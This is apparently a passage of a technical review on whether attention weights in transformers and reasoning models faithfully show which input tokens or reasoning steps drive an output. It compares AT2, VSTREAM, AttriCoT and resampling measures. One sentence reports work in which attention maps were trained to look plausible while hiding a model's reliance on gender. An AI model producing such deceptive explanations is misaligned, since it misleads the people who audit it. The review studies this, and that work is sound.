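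In the fourth, a simple network processed each word without context and then combined the words using a set of weights. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights taken from the LSTM, and 0.700 with weights taken from the adversary. This suggests that the LSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task, although on one dataset, about types of anaemia, the adversary's weights did just as well. The result is evidence about which words help to classify a review, but the LSTM could have reached its own prediction differently.

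Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can serve as a plausible explanation and that the trained weights reflect something meaningful, but that the adversaries' alternative weights should worry anyone looking for the one true account of how a model links input and output. *Thought Anchors* depends on the sentences that receive attention having large effects, not on the explanation being unique, so the weak correlations are more worrying for it than the alternative weights.

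### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision.

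One of their designs resembles the sentence-level analysis of reasoning traces, because its last attention layer weights whole sentences. In about 8% to 12% of documents, erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision while erasing a random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of documents neither erasure changed the decision, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

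Serrano and Smith point out that redundancy explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. They therefore also erased items one at a time, starting with the most attended, until the model's decision changed, and then repeated the test with items ranked by gradients. If attention ranked the decisive items first, no other ranking should change the decision with fewer erasures. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into their vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for over half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

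The test would need changes to work on a reasoning model. A changed decision is substantial when there are five or ten classes, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and almost any erasure might replace one word with a synonym. Reasoning traces probably do have the same redundancy, since they often contain repeated results or checks by a second method.

The success of gradients raises the question of why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, attributes this question to Bastings and Filippova. Attention takes much less compute than resampling, but so do gradients, which need one extra backward pass through the model for each output of interest. The best argument for receiver heads is that a gradient with respect to the input does not show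 which component carried the information. Someone who only wants to rank the sentences has less reason to prefer attention.

### Attention that people find convincing

Attention maps can also mislead people. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that plausible but unfaithful attention maps could convince people that a model ignored gender when its predictions relied on it.

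Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied tasks on which attention agrees well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention still does not help people trust and rely on a model appropriately. However, their study measures how useful attention is to people, and an explanation could be faithful without being useful.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) reports a more hopeful result. Its models had to judge how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. To measure faithfulness, the researchers counted how many words one must check, in descending order of attention, before reaching the word that influences the prediction most. Ordinary attention did badly on one of the tasks. Training the attention to match words that human annotators had marked made it faithful and raised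 the models' scores by 4 to 8 points. So attention isn't inherently unfaithful. But the annotators' job was easy, because one or two words usually determine how a sentence describes somebody. To mark the decisive steps of a long proof, annotators would already need to know which steps the model used.

### What carries over to language models

The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer directly before the decision, so researchers could replace its weights and leave everything else intact. In a reasoning model, changing one head in an early layer changes the vectors that later heads use to compute their queries and keys, and the output is a long text rather than one of two classes. Changing the weights without changing the output would therefore probably be harder. The classifier experiments provide weak evidence for this. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had a much larger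 effect on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles.

For a single head, though, alternative weights always exist once the text is long enough. Suppose the head's values have 128 entries, a common size. New weights must then reproduce the output's 128 entries and still sum to 1, which makes 129 conditions. A trace of 4,208 tokens has 4,208 weights at its last position, so they can vary in at least 4,079 independent ways without changing the head's output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier work that removes this freedom by isolating an "effective attention" part of the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply still applies, because the head computed only one of the possible sets of weights.

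Experiments with transformers are needed to tell whether the tests in classifiers reflect a wider problem. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a bonus to these tokens' scores in every head. In the two models with reported figures, average attention to nearby tokens of these types rose by 16% and 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They seemed to get worse in a Llama model with 3 billion, though only two runs support this. In a fourth model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Replacing such tokens in the text, however, harmed predictions in ways that differed between models.

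Dangal and Shakya's experiment supports the conclusion that more attention on average does not mean more use. They go further and conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain and not through the attention they receive. That can't be literally true, because the content can reach other positions only through attention. The experiment also applied the same bonus to every head, including heads for which those tokens are irrelevant, and the models were predicting ordinary encyclopaedia text, not reasoning through problems.

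*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with causal effects in a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. It measures effects by activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from another input. Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head listed for comparison. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, but 11 was not in the top ten. Attention did correctly show that positions with prime numbers matter in general. If reasoning models behave similarly, attention might identify the right kind of sentence, such as plans, but be a poor guide to which plan mattered.

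### What a weight multiplies

The formula for a head's output helps explain these mismatches. Each weight multiplies a value, so the weight is only one factor in what a token contributes. Suppose a head attends to three tokens as follows.

| | Attention weight | Length of the value | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second token | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
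| Third token | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

A token can receive 70% of a head's attention and still contribute least to the head's output, while the least attended token contributes most. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed multiplying each token's attention weight by its value vector, after the head's output matrix has transformed that vector, and measuring the length of the result.

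They applied this to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole passage at once. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to punctuation and to the separator that marks the end of a passage. The vectors at these tokens were short, so they contributed little despite their large weights. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. A head seems to attend there when it has nothing useful to collect. Attention sinks in language models raise a similar concern about receiver heads.

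The problem was much milder for most other tokens. Their weights and vector lengths were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and lengths within a head typically differed from the head's average by about 22%. With differences of that size, a token that gets three times the attention of another will nearly always contribute more. Reversals as extreme as the one in the table require unusual tokens or unusual heads, such as the most variable head, where the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

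Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention was unrelated to how common a word is. This could matter for reasoning traces, because planning and doubting sentences consist largely of common words, as in "Wait, let me try that again", whereas calculations are full of numbers and symbols. If reasoning models also shorten the vectors of common words, raw attention exaggerates the contribution of plans compared with calculations, and the tendency of receiver heads to attend to plans would be partly an artefact. One could check this by recomputing the receiver-head scores with each weight multiplied by the length of its vector.

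A vector's length doesn't measure its direction. If the contributions of the second and third tokens in the table point in exactly opposite directions, their lengths of 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 0.3. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later component responds to, and so have no effect on the output.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies the attention weight, the length of the value and the head's causal effect, which is the change in the probability of a chosen answer after patching the head's output. This gives little credit to heads that attend strongly but have no influence on the answer. But each head has only one causal effect per problem, and the method divides it among tokens in proportion to attention weight times value length. A token for which that product is 0.5 gets two and a half times the credit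 of one for which it is 0.2, even if the second token supplied everything the answer depended on.

### Positions that hold other tokens' information

Even a measure that handled values perfectly would only show which positions a head draws on, and after the first layer, the vector at each position also holds information from other tokens. The classifiers provide direct evidence that this mixing matters. When Serrano and Smith replaced a recurrent network with one that mixed in only a word's closest neighbours, far fewer erasures were enough to change the decision, and with no mixing, even fewer were enough. Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each word's vector in recurrent classifiers close to its original embedding, for instance by penalizing the distance between them, and report that this makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation.

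Nobody applies such a penalty to a reasoning model, and its many layers give information more chances to move between tokens. If a head in layer 5 copies a result from sentence 12 to the full stop of sentence 13, the sentence-by-sentence matrix for a head in layer 30 may show high attention to sentence 13, although changing sentence 12 is what would alter the answer. Including attention from layer 5 would help, but only if the researcher knew to look at that head.

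In a long reasoning trace, the prompt can also influence a new token indirectly, through the earlier sentences that the model generated and now takes as input. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that methods which relate each new token directly to the prompt miss this influence. They instead build a graph of how much each piece of output depends on the prompt and on earlier output, with shares that sum to 1, and then add up the shares along all paths.

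Suppose a prompt contains facts A and B. The model writes a step that depends on A with weight 0.9 and on B with weight 0.1. It then gives an answer that depends on the step with weight 0.7, on A directly with weight 0.1 and on B directly with weight 0.2. If we count only direct links, B matters twice as much as A. If we also count the paths through the step, A gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. Walker and Ewetz report that their approach improves measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average. The method is only as good as the individual links, though, and if those are attention weights that ignore the values, multiplying them along a path compounds the errors.

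### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a sentence supports the answer or counts against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". A classifier that labels the review negative may attend to both phrases, but only the second supports that label.

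Their test removes the item with the largest weight and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the item supported the prediction, confidence should fall, so a rise counts as a violation. The table shows the share of violations for raw attention and for three versions that multiply each attention weight by a gradient, which estimates how the prediction would respond to a change in that weight.

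| | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention largely to its lack of a sign, but their figures suggest that this is only about half of the problem. The version in the last row also has no sign, yet it removes at least as many violations as the version with only a sign. Its advantage over raw attention must come from choosing items that have a larger effect, since the most influential items in these tasks usually support the prediction. Raw attention often chooses an item that hardly matters, and removing it can slightly raise or lower the confidence.

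Multiplying attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, did not solve the problem, because a length has no sign. Violations also became more common as the networks got deeper. That is a concern for reasoning models with dozens of layers, although the experiment on depth used small recurrent and convolutional classifiers.

This mistake is easy to make when interpreting mathematical reasoning. A trace may contain a wrong result, an expression of doubt about it and a corrected result. Attention from later sentences to the wrong result may help the model avoid reusing it. The wrong result could then have a high receiver-head score even though it lowered the chance of a correct answer.

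But claims about importance do not always need a sign. A thought anchor can affect the answer in either direction, so attention would still meet most of Bogdan and colleagues' needs if it identified the influential sentences without showing which way they pushed. The sign is essential when someone uses attention to argue that a step justified the answer, for example when checking whether a medical recommendation was based on the right symptom.

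### Which readings each objection defeats

Some of these objections apply mainly to averaged attention weights. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a method that weights each reasoning step by the attention it gets from the answer, averaged over all tokens, layers and heads. In a model with 1,920 heads, one head that gave a step's tokens an average weight of 0.02 would add only about 0.00001 to this average, even if it carried all the information from that step that the answer depended on. Dangal and Shakya's results count more against such averages than against receiver heads, which Bogdan and colleagues select because most heads are uninformative.

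The weak correlations in the 2019 classifiers don't rule out that selected heads track importance either. Each classifier had a single set of attention weights that had to serve every purpose, whereas in a model with hundreds of heads, some could track importance well even if most do not. Similarly, reading one layer or only direct links fails when information is relayed, but a method that follows information through several layers can at least try to account for relays.

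The objections about values and signs apply to every head. Selecting heads by kurtosis doesn't help, because kurtosis depends only on the weights, and a head that collects almost nothing from a sentence can have the same kurtosis as one that copies a crucial result. Mixing also affects individual heads in every layer after the first, so their weights can show that a head attended to the position of sentence 12, but not that it retrieved what sentence 12 states.

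Xu and colleagues proved that a token with a very small attention weight has a limited direct effect, unless the vectors involved are exceptionally large. A high weight does not guarantee a large effect, because the token's value vector may be close to zero. Attention could therefore be more reliable for ruling out direct links between sentences than for finding the important ones. Learning a separate weight for each head from intervention results can discount heads that have little effect, but it cannot correct for differences between the tokens a head attends to, because the same weight applies to all of them.

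## The view that attention becomes evidence once it is calibrated against interventions

Some researchers accept the case against averaged attention but think that the attention of certain heads does predict what happens when someone removes part of the text, and that experiments can find those heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) turned this idea into a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention) in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*.

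One of their examples shows why the choice of head matters. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, is given a report on an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answers 21 yards and adds that his three goals measured 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attends strongly to these numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to passages that seem unrelated to the question. Averaging over all heads obscures the useful pattern.

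### How AT2 works

AT2 divides the text before a response into sources, which can be sentences or single tokens, and scores how much each source influences one sentence of the response. A source counts as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to produce that sentence.

To learn which heads to rely on, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a finished text and hide a random set of sources, each with a probability of one half. They do this by blocking attention to the hidden tokens in every layer and head, which amounts to attention suppression of many sources at once. They then record the probability that the model gives to the original response sentence. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 texts and fit one coefficient per head, so that attention to the remaining sources predicts the recorded probabilities. The score of a source s is

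score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Here θₕ is the coefficient for head h, and Aₕ(s) is the attention that the head gives to the source from the response sentence. This attention is averaged over the sentence's tokens and summed over the source's tokens. The predicted result of hiding some sources is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. Once the coefficients are known, scoring a new text requires only its attention weights.

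This method sums over a source's tokens, whereas the sentence matrix of Bogdan and colleagues uses averages. A long sentence can therefore score higher just because it is long, but hiding it also removes more tokens. The coefficients can be negative, so a score can count against a source, unlike a raw attention weight.

The fit first converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. It then starts from equal coefficients, equivalent to plain averaging, and adjusts them to raise the correlation between predictions and results. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every coefficient would not change it. AT2's scores therefore rank the sources of one text but don't measure how far removing a source would lower the probability, and one source would score highest even if the response sentence depended on none of them.

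### An example with two heads

Suppose a model has two heads and the text has two sources, A and B. In the fit, head 1 has a coefficient of 1 and head 2 has a coefficient of 0.1.

| | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Source B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.11 |

The plain average ranks B first because of head 2, while AT2 ranks A first. Which ranking is right depends on how the model responds when each source is hidden. Suppose the response sentence has a probability of 0.80 with both sources present, 0.70 with only A, 0.20 with only B, and 0.10 with neither. Starting from both sources, hiding A lowers the probability by 0.60 and hiding B lowers it by 0.10, which supports AT2's ranking. Across these four cases, predictions correlate with the converted probabilities at 0.74 when the coefficients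 are equal, and at more than 0.99 when they are 1 and 0.1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores with two tests. The top-k drop hides the k highest-scoring sources and measures how much the log probability of the response falls:

top-k drop = log p(response, all sources present) − log p(response, top k hidden)

With k = 1, AT2 selects A, and hiding it gives a drop of log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. The plain average selects B, and hiding it gives a drop of log(0.80/0.70), or 0.13.

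The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers more than the top few sources. It is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and measured results of hiding many random sets of sources. In the example, AT2 scores 1, and the plain average scores 0.8 even though it puts the two sources in the wrong order. Its score is still high because, like AT2, it correctly predicts that hiding everything does the most harm and hiding nothing the least, and these are two of only four cases. This effect is weaker with more sources but doesn't vanish, so an LDS above zero is not in itself evidence of a good ranking.

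### Results for a model's earlier thoughts

To study reasoning traces, Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed sentences in the final responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to the model's thoughts and, when the prompt included a passage, to that passage. They used 400 examples each from DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and Global Opinions QA, which asks for opinions on matters such as gun ownership. This is some of the little evidence from outside mathematics.

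They compared AT2 with attention averaged over all heads, with gradients, and with direct ablation. For direct ablation, they fitted a separate linear model to each text, with one coefficient per source, using 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations of that text. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on both tests, whether the sources were tokens or sentences. It did about as well as direct ablation with a substantial number of ablations, although it used no ablations of the texts being evaluated.

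Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have no thinking stage, gave similar results on the task of attributing a response to documents in the prompt. Averaged attention did especially badly in Phi-3.5-mini, yet AT2 still came close to direct ablation. That model's attention weights evidently contained the information needed for attribution, but averaging obscured it.

These results reverse part of what Serrano and Smith found in text classifiers, where gradients often beat attention. In a classifier with a single attention layer, there are no better heads to choose from. But the gradient measure in this comparison only added up the sizes of the gradients at a source's tokens, and more elaborate gradient methods are harder to beat.

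### Reasoning about images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images. Its method, VSTREAM, estimates which regions of an image each reasoning step depends on. It divides the image into regions such as objects or blocks of text, hides random sets of them and fits one coefficient per head, again with 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

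They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The table gives averages over these five areas for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP traces relevance backwards through the network, and TAM uses the model's intermediate activity.

| | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
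| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Averaged attention is only a little better than random scores, but the same attention weights match the best of the slower methods once each head has its own coefficient. The other three models show the same pattern, with an LDS of 0.70 for VSTREAM and 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention. These results are the clearest numerical support for the view, but they concern which parts of a picture a step uses. A step's use of earlier steps may be harder to predict, because text in a trace repeats and builds on itself in ways that regions of a picture do not.

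### Why a head attends where it does

AT2 can show that a head's attention is informative, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to a particular sentence. Franco and Crovella (2025) study that question in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components that caused it to do so. They also look for the smallest part of what those components wrote into the tokens' vectors without which the head would not have attended there. They call this part a signal.

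A head's score for the current token d and an earlier token s, before the softmax, depends on the two tokens' vectors x and a matrix Ω that combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions u and v, each with a strength σ:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

A pair of directions (u, v) adds to the attention score only if the current token's vector has a component along u and the earlier token's vector has one along v. Franco and Crovella found that a few pairs usually account for a head attending to one token over others. Each token's vector is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so they can work out which components supplied those directions. The method takes one forward pass and avoids patching, which, according to *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), can miss alternative pathways.

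The softmax complicates the tracing, because a weight depends on every token's score. The original method used a linear substitute, which the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines as the token's score minus the average score of the others. If a token scores 2 and the other two score 0, the substitute is 2 and the real attention weight is 0.79. If the others score 2 and −2 instead, the substitute is still 2, but the weight falls to 0.50 because one of them now has the same score as the token.

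In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced the substitute with the real weights. Their method removes one signal after another until the attention weight drops below a threshold. This made the traces far smaller. For a task in which Gemma-2 2B must complete a sentence with the right person's name, the average number of components fell from 688 to 87, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were spurious. The team also had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts that activate the signal better than it fitted random texts. This was true for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

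Traces of this sort could help show whether receiver heads attend to planning sentences because of what they propose or because of openings such as "Wait". If the signal came from the opening word, the attention would be poor evidence that the plan mattered. But these experiments used short prompts and models of at most 2 billion parameters. A long reasoning trace in a larger model would have many more signals, and perhaps fewer that anyone could describe. The method also explains only where a head attends, not what it retrieves from there.

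### Prediction and mechanism

A head can get a high coefficient from AT2 without carrying any information to the response. For example, head 1 might copy a result from sentence 12 into the answer, while head 2 attends to the same tokens but contributes nothing the model uses. Hiding sentence 12 would lower the probability of the answer, and both heads' attention would predict the drop equally well, so the fit could split the weight equally between them or give it all to head 2.

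The experiments hide sources from all heads at once, so the recorded probabilities show which sources mattered but not directly which head carried their effect. Heads also often overlap, since even random heads tend to favour the same sentences. Only experiments that switch heads off can show which one carries the effect.

AT2 simplifies by giving each head one fixed coefficient. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads. For example, a head might supply a result in most texts but be redundant when another head has already supplied it, and AT2 would give it the same coefficient in both cases.

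This matters mainly to anyone who wants to cite a high coefficient as proof that a particular head uses certain reasoning steps. Someone who only wants to know which sentences affected a response needs only accurate predictions, and AT2 provides them in the settings where Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it.

AT2 offers a way to check the claim about receiver heads. If high kurtosis identifies heads whose attention marks influential steps, those heads should tend to have high AT2 coefficients. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the large coefficients are spread across the layers, while in Phi-3.5-mini they are concentrated in the middle layers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* also applied the kurtosis procedure to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so researchers could compare how kurtosis and the coefficients rank the heads of that model. They would first need to refit the coefficients with sentences of the trace as targets,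 because AT2 used sentences of the final response and receiver heads concern attention within the trace.

### Whether the coefficients transfer

Each set of coefficients applies to only one model, because head 4 of layer 19 may do something different in another model. Within a model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself. For thoughts, the general dataset was AGIEval, which contains exam problems in law, logic and mathematics, and the coefficients also worked on reading passages and opinion questions.

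Kang and colleagues found larger losses when transferring between visual tasks. The LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 when they trained and tested on the same area, and 0.53 to 0.65 when they tested on a different one. They report that most pairs retained 75% to 90% of the performance, but random scores already reach about 0.31. On average, about two thirds of the advantage over random scores remained. Every transferred set of coefficients still did better than averaged attention. Training on a mixture of all five areas removed the loss, which may also explain why AT2 transferred well, since AGIEval is itself a mixture.

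A more worrying failure is that the coefficients were less accurate on traces that led to wrong answers, which people have most reason to inspect. On correct traces, the match between predicted and measured effects stayed stable from start to finish, but on incorrect ones it began to fall about 20% of the way through. Kang and colleagues treat the fall as an early warning that the reasoning has gone wrong. But they trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly, so the fall could equally come from that choice. Adding incorrect traces to the training set would test this.

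### Unusual inputs and indirect effects

Text with half its content hidden was probably absent from the model's training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always trained AT2 with single tokens as sources, so the model had to assign probabilities with about half the tokens missing. With sentences as sources, nearly all random sets from a trace of 144 sentences would hide between 54 and 90 of them. The coefficients therefore describe how the model behaves when much of the text is missing, and it could use an intact trace differently. The tests have the same weakness because the LDS also comes from hiding random halves, so a method that learned only the effects of missing text would score well.

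Hiding many sources together can detect the effect of a result that the trace states twice. Removing sentences one at a time misses this effect because the other copy remains, but a random set will include both statements a quarter of the time. A linear fit would then credit each statement with half of the total effect.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original text in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or other unit at a time and measures how the log probability of every later unit changes. A variant that also deleted random pairs did only slightly better. This suggests redundancy was a small problem in their traces, although random pairs would rarely include both copies of a repeated result.

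Both methods leave the later text unchanged, so they can miss an influence that reaches the answer through later sentences. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem with AttnLRP in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to find several linked items in a long prompt. When the model answered directly, AttnLRP ranked 26% of the tokens known to matter in the top 10% of the prompt's tokens. When the model reasoned first, the figure fell to 9%, because AttnLRP assigned the scores to the reasoning instead.

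Pan and colleagues recover some of the lost influence by attributing the answer to the reasoning, then attributing the highest-scoring parts of the reasoning to earlier text. AT2 could do the same with coefficients fitted to sentences of the trace, but each extra attribution step would add errors.

### The cost compared with resampling

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, with 100 continuations per sentence, requires generating about 30 million tokens if the continuations are about as long as the text they replace. Within each continuation, the model generates tokens one after another. AttriCoT runs one forward pass for each unit of the trace and the prompt, which comes to about 600,000 tokens for the trace's 144 sentences, and each pass processes all its tokens in parallel. AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass per text, even if it has to recompute the attention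 weights.

However, training AT2 takes 64,000 forward passes of 4,208 tokens each, or about 270 million tokens in total. That is as many as it takes to resample nine traces, or to delete every sentence in turn from about 440. Someone studying a few traces would do better to delete sentences directly, while someone monitoring thousands of traces from one model would soon save more computation than the training used. The *at2* package on PyPI includes trained coefficients for a few popular models, so people using those models can skip the training.

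Wei and colleagues tried a way of using attention that needs only one full forward pass, but it did not work well. It sets the attention to a sentence to zero in one layer and uses a small network to estimate the effect on the output. They tested rankings by deleting the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and adding up the drops in log probability. On school-level mathematics problems, the best version of this method scored between 35% and 51% of AttriCoT's result, depending on the model. The test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT also deletes text, and the attention method had no separate coefficient for each head, so the result doesn't count directly against AT2. But it shows that intervening on attention is not enough to make attention a good guide.

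AT2 and AttriCoT need less computation than resampling, but they also measure something different. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, while AT2 and AttriCoT measure how probable the existing text remains when part of what came before is missing. So even if AT2 were perfectly calibrated, it and resampling could identify different sentences as the most important in a trace.

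## What counts as an important step

A step can be important because the answer would have been different without it, because later sentences draw on it, or because the remaining steps are not enough to reach the answer. Different steps may be important in each sense, and attention might track only one of them, so the three views differ partly over what to compare attention with. Researchers have proposed several measures of importance, all based on experiments that change the trace or block the model's access to parts of it.

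### Forcing an early answer

The simplest measure stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this by adding words that open a final answer, 100 times at each position, and comparing the answers before and after each sentence:

forced-answer importance of i = KL(forced answers before i ‖ forced answers after i)

Calculations score highest because they supply the results a model uses when it has to answer immediately. A plan may not change that immediate answer, even if it will lead to the right one thirty sentences later.

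Forced answers are a good guide to when a trace contains enough to answer from, but a poor one to how the model reached that point. Suppose a trace needs a certain calculation, and the model always does it near the end. Forced answers are then wrong at every earlier position, so the measure gives no credit to the sentences that led the model to the calculation.

### Letting the model write on

Resampling avoids this problem because the model finishes its reasoning before it answers. In the formulas below, "with i" means the model continues after sentence i, and "without i" means it continues from just before sentence i and writes a new sentence in its place.

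resampling importance of i = KL(answers without i ‖ answers with i)

counterfactual importance of i = KL(answers without i, new sentence differs in meaning ‖ answers with i)

The second formula adds a similarity filter. If the model writes nearly the same sentence again, the continuation is weak evidence of what would have happened without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert the old and new sentences into vectors with a small embedding model, and keep only continuations where the vectors' cosine similarity is below 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity, so the filter keeps about half of all continuations.

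Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prefer a signed measure from reinforcement learning, called the advantage:

advantage of i = P(target answer with i) − P(target answer without i)

The target answer can be either the correct answer or the one the original trace gave. There is no filter. A step counts as consequential if, with at least 95% confidence, it changes the probability of the target answer by more than 0.1 in either direction.

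These measures can diverge widely. Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible answers, and 90% of continuations are correct after a certain planning sentence. If the model replaces that sentence with one that means the same, 90% are still correct, but if the replacement means something different, only 30% are.

| | Correct without the sentence | Resampling importance | Counterfactual importance | Advantage |
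|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the plan half of the time | 60% | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| The model repeats the plan 90% of the time | 84% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.06 |

The plan makes the same difference in both rows, but in the second row it is overdetermined, meaning the model would almost certainly have produced the same idea anyway. Overdetermination reduces resampling importance and advantage to almost nothing, while counterfactual importance stays the same. However, the filter leaves only 10 of 100 continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable at about that number. They also write that resampling importance may overestimate overdetermined sentences, but the example suggests that it underestimates them, since similar replacements lead to similar answers and pull the divergence towards zero.

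How often this happens depends on the type of sentence. Plans and expressions of uncertainty are often replaced by something different. Calculations are replaced much less often, because once a trace contains "6 × 65536 =", there is little to write except the product.

### Which types of sentence score highest

Bogdan and colleagues found that counterfactual importance reverses the ranking by forced answers. It ranks planning and uncertainty sentences above calculations and recalled facts, both in their main model and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They argue that this measure is more informative because the plan before a calculation may settle its result.

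The filter may account for some of the reversal, though. An embedding model gives almost the same embedding to "6 × 65536 = 393216" and to the same line with a wrong product, so the filter would probably treat them as having the same meaning and discard the continuation with the mistake. If so, a calculation's counterfactual importance hardly reflects the effect of getting it wrong, which is the most obvious way for a calculation to matter.

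The results of Du and colleagues give some support to this suspicion. They sampled 50 continuations at each step of traces by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can work with or without a long thinking stage. With thinking on, the steps most often consequential in correct traces were calculations and uncertainty management. With thinking off, they were uncertainty management and self-checking, which ranks low on counterfactual importance. The comparison is imperfect because their steps are blocks of text between blank lines, which may contain both a plan and the calculation that follows. Still, it is too early to say that plans generally matter more than calculations. Only uncertainty sentences rank high under both measures.

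A step's type is a weak guide to how much that step matters. In one geometry trace, two steps that any sensible classifier would put in the same category were followed by different results. The step "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" did not change the probability of the final answer. A later step raised the possibility that point A was misplaced, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

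Du and colleagues object to KL divergence because it doesn't measure direction and it counts shifts between answers that aren't of interest. Suppose half of the continuations are correct both with and without a sentence, but between the two cases the wrong answer "20" falls from 40% of continuations to 10%, and the wrong answer "18" rises from 10% to 40%. The divergence is 0.42, more than for the plan in the first row of the table, although the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know why the model made a particular mistake would care about such a shift.

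Advantage can also miss steps that the answer logically depends on. If a strong model evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point, the step that works out a subexpression has zero advantage. Du and colleagues accept this because the step doesn't make the answer any more predictable. It is a bigger problem for the debate about attention. When a head retrieves the subexpression's value, it retrieves information the answer depends on, but a comparison with advantage would count that as a failure of attention.

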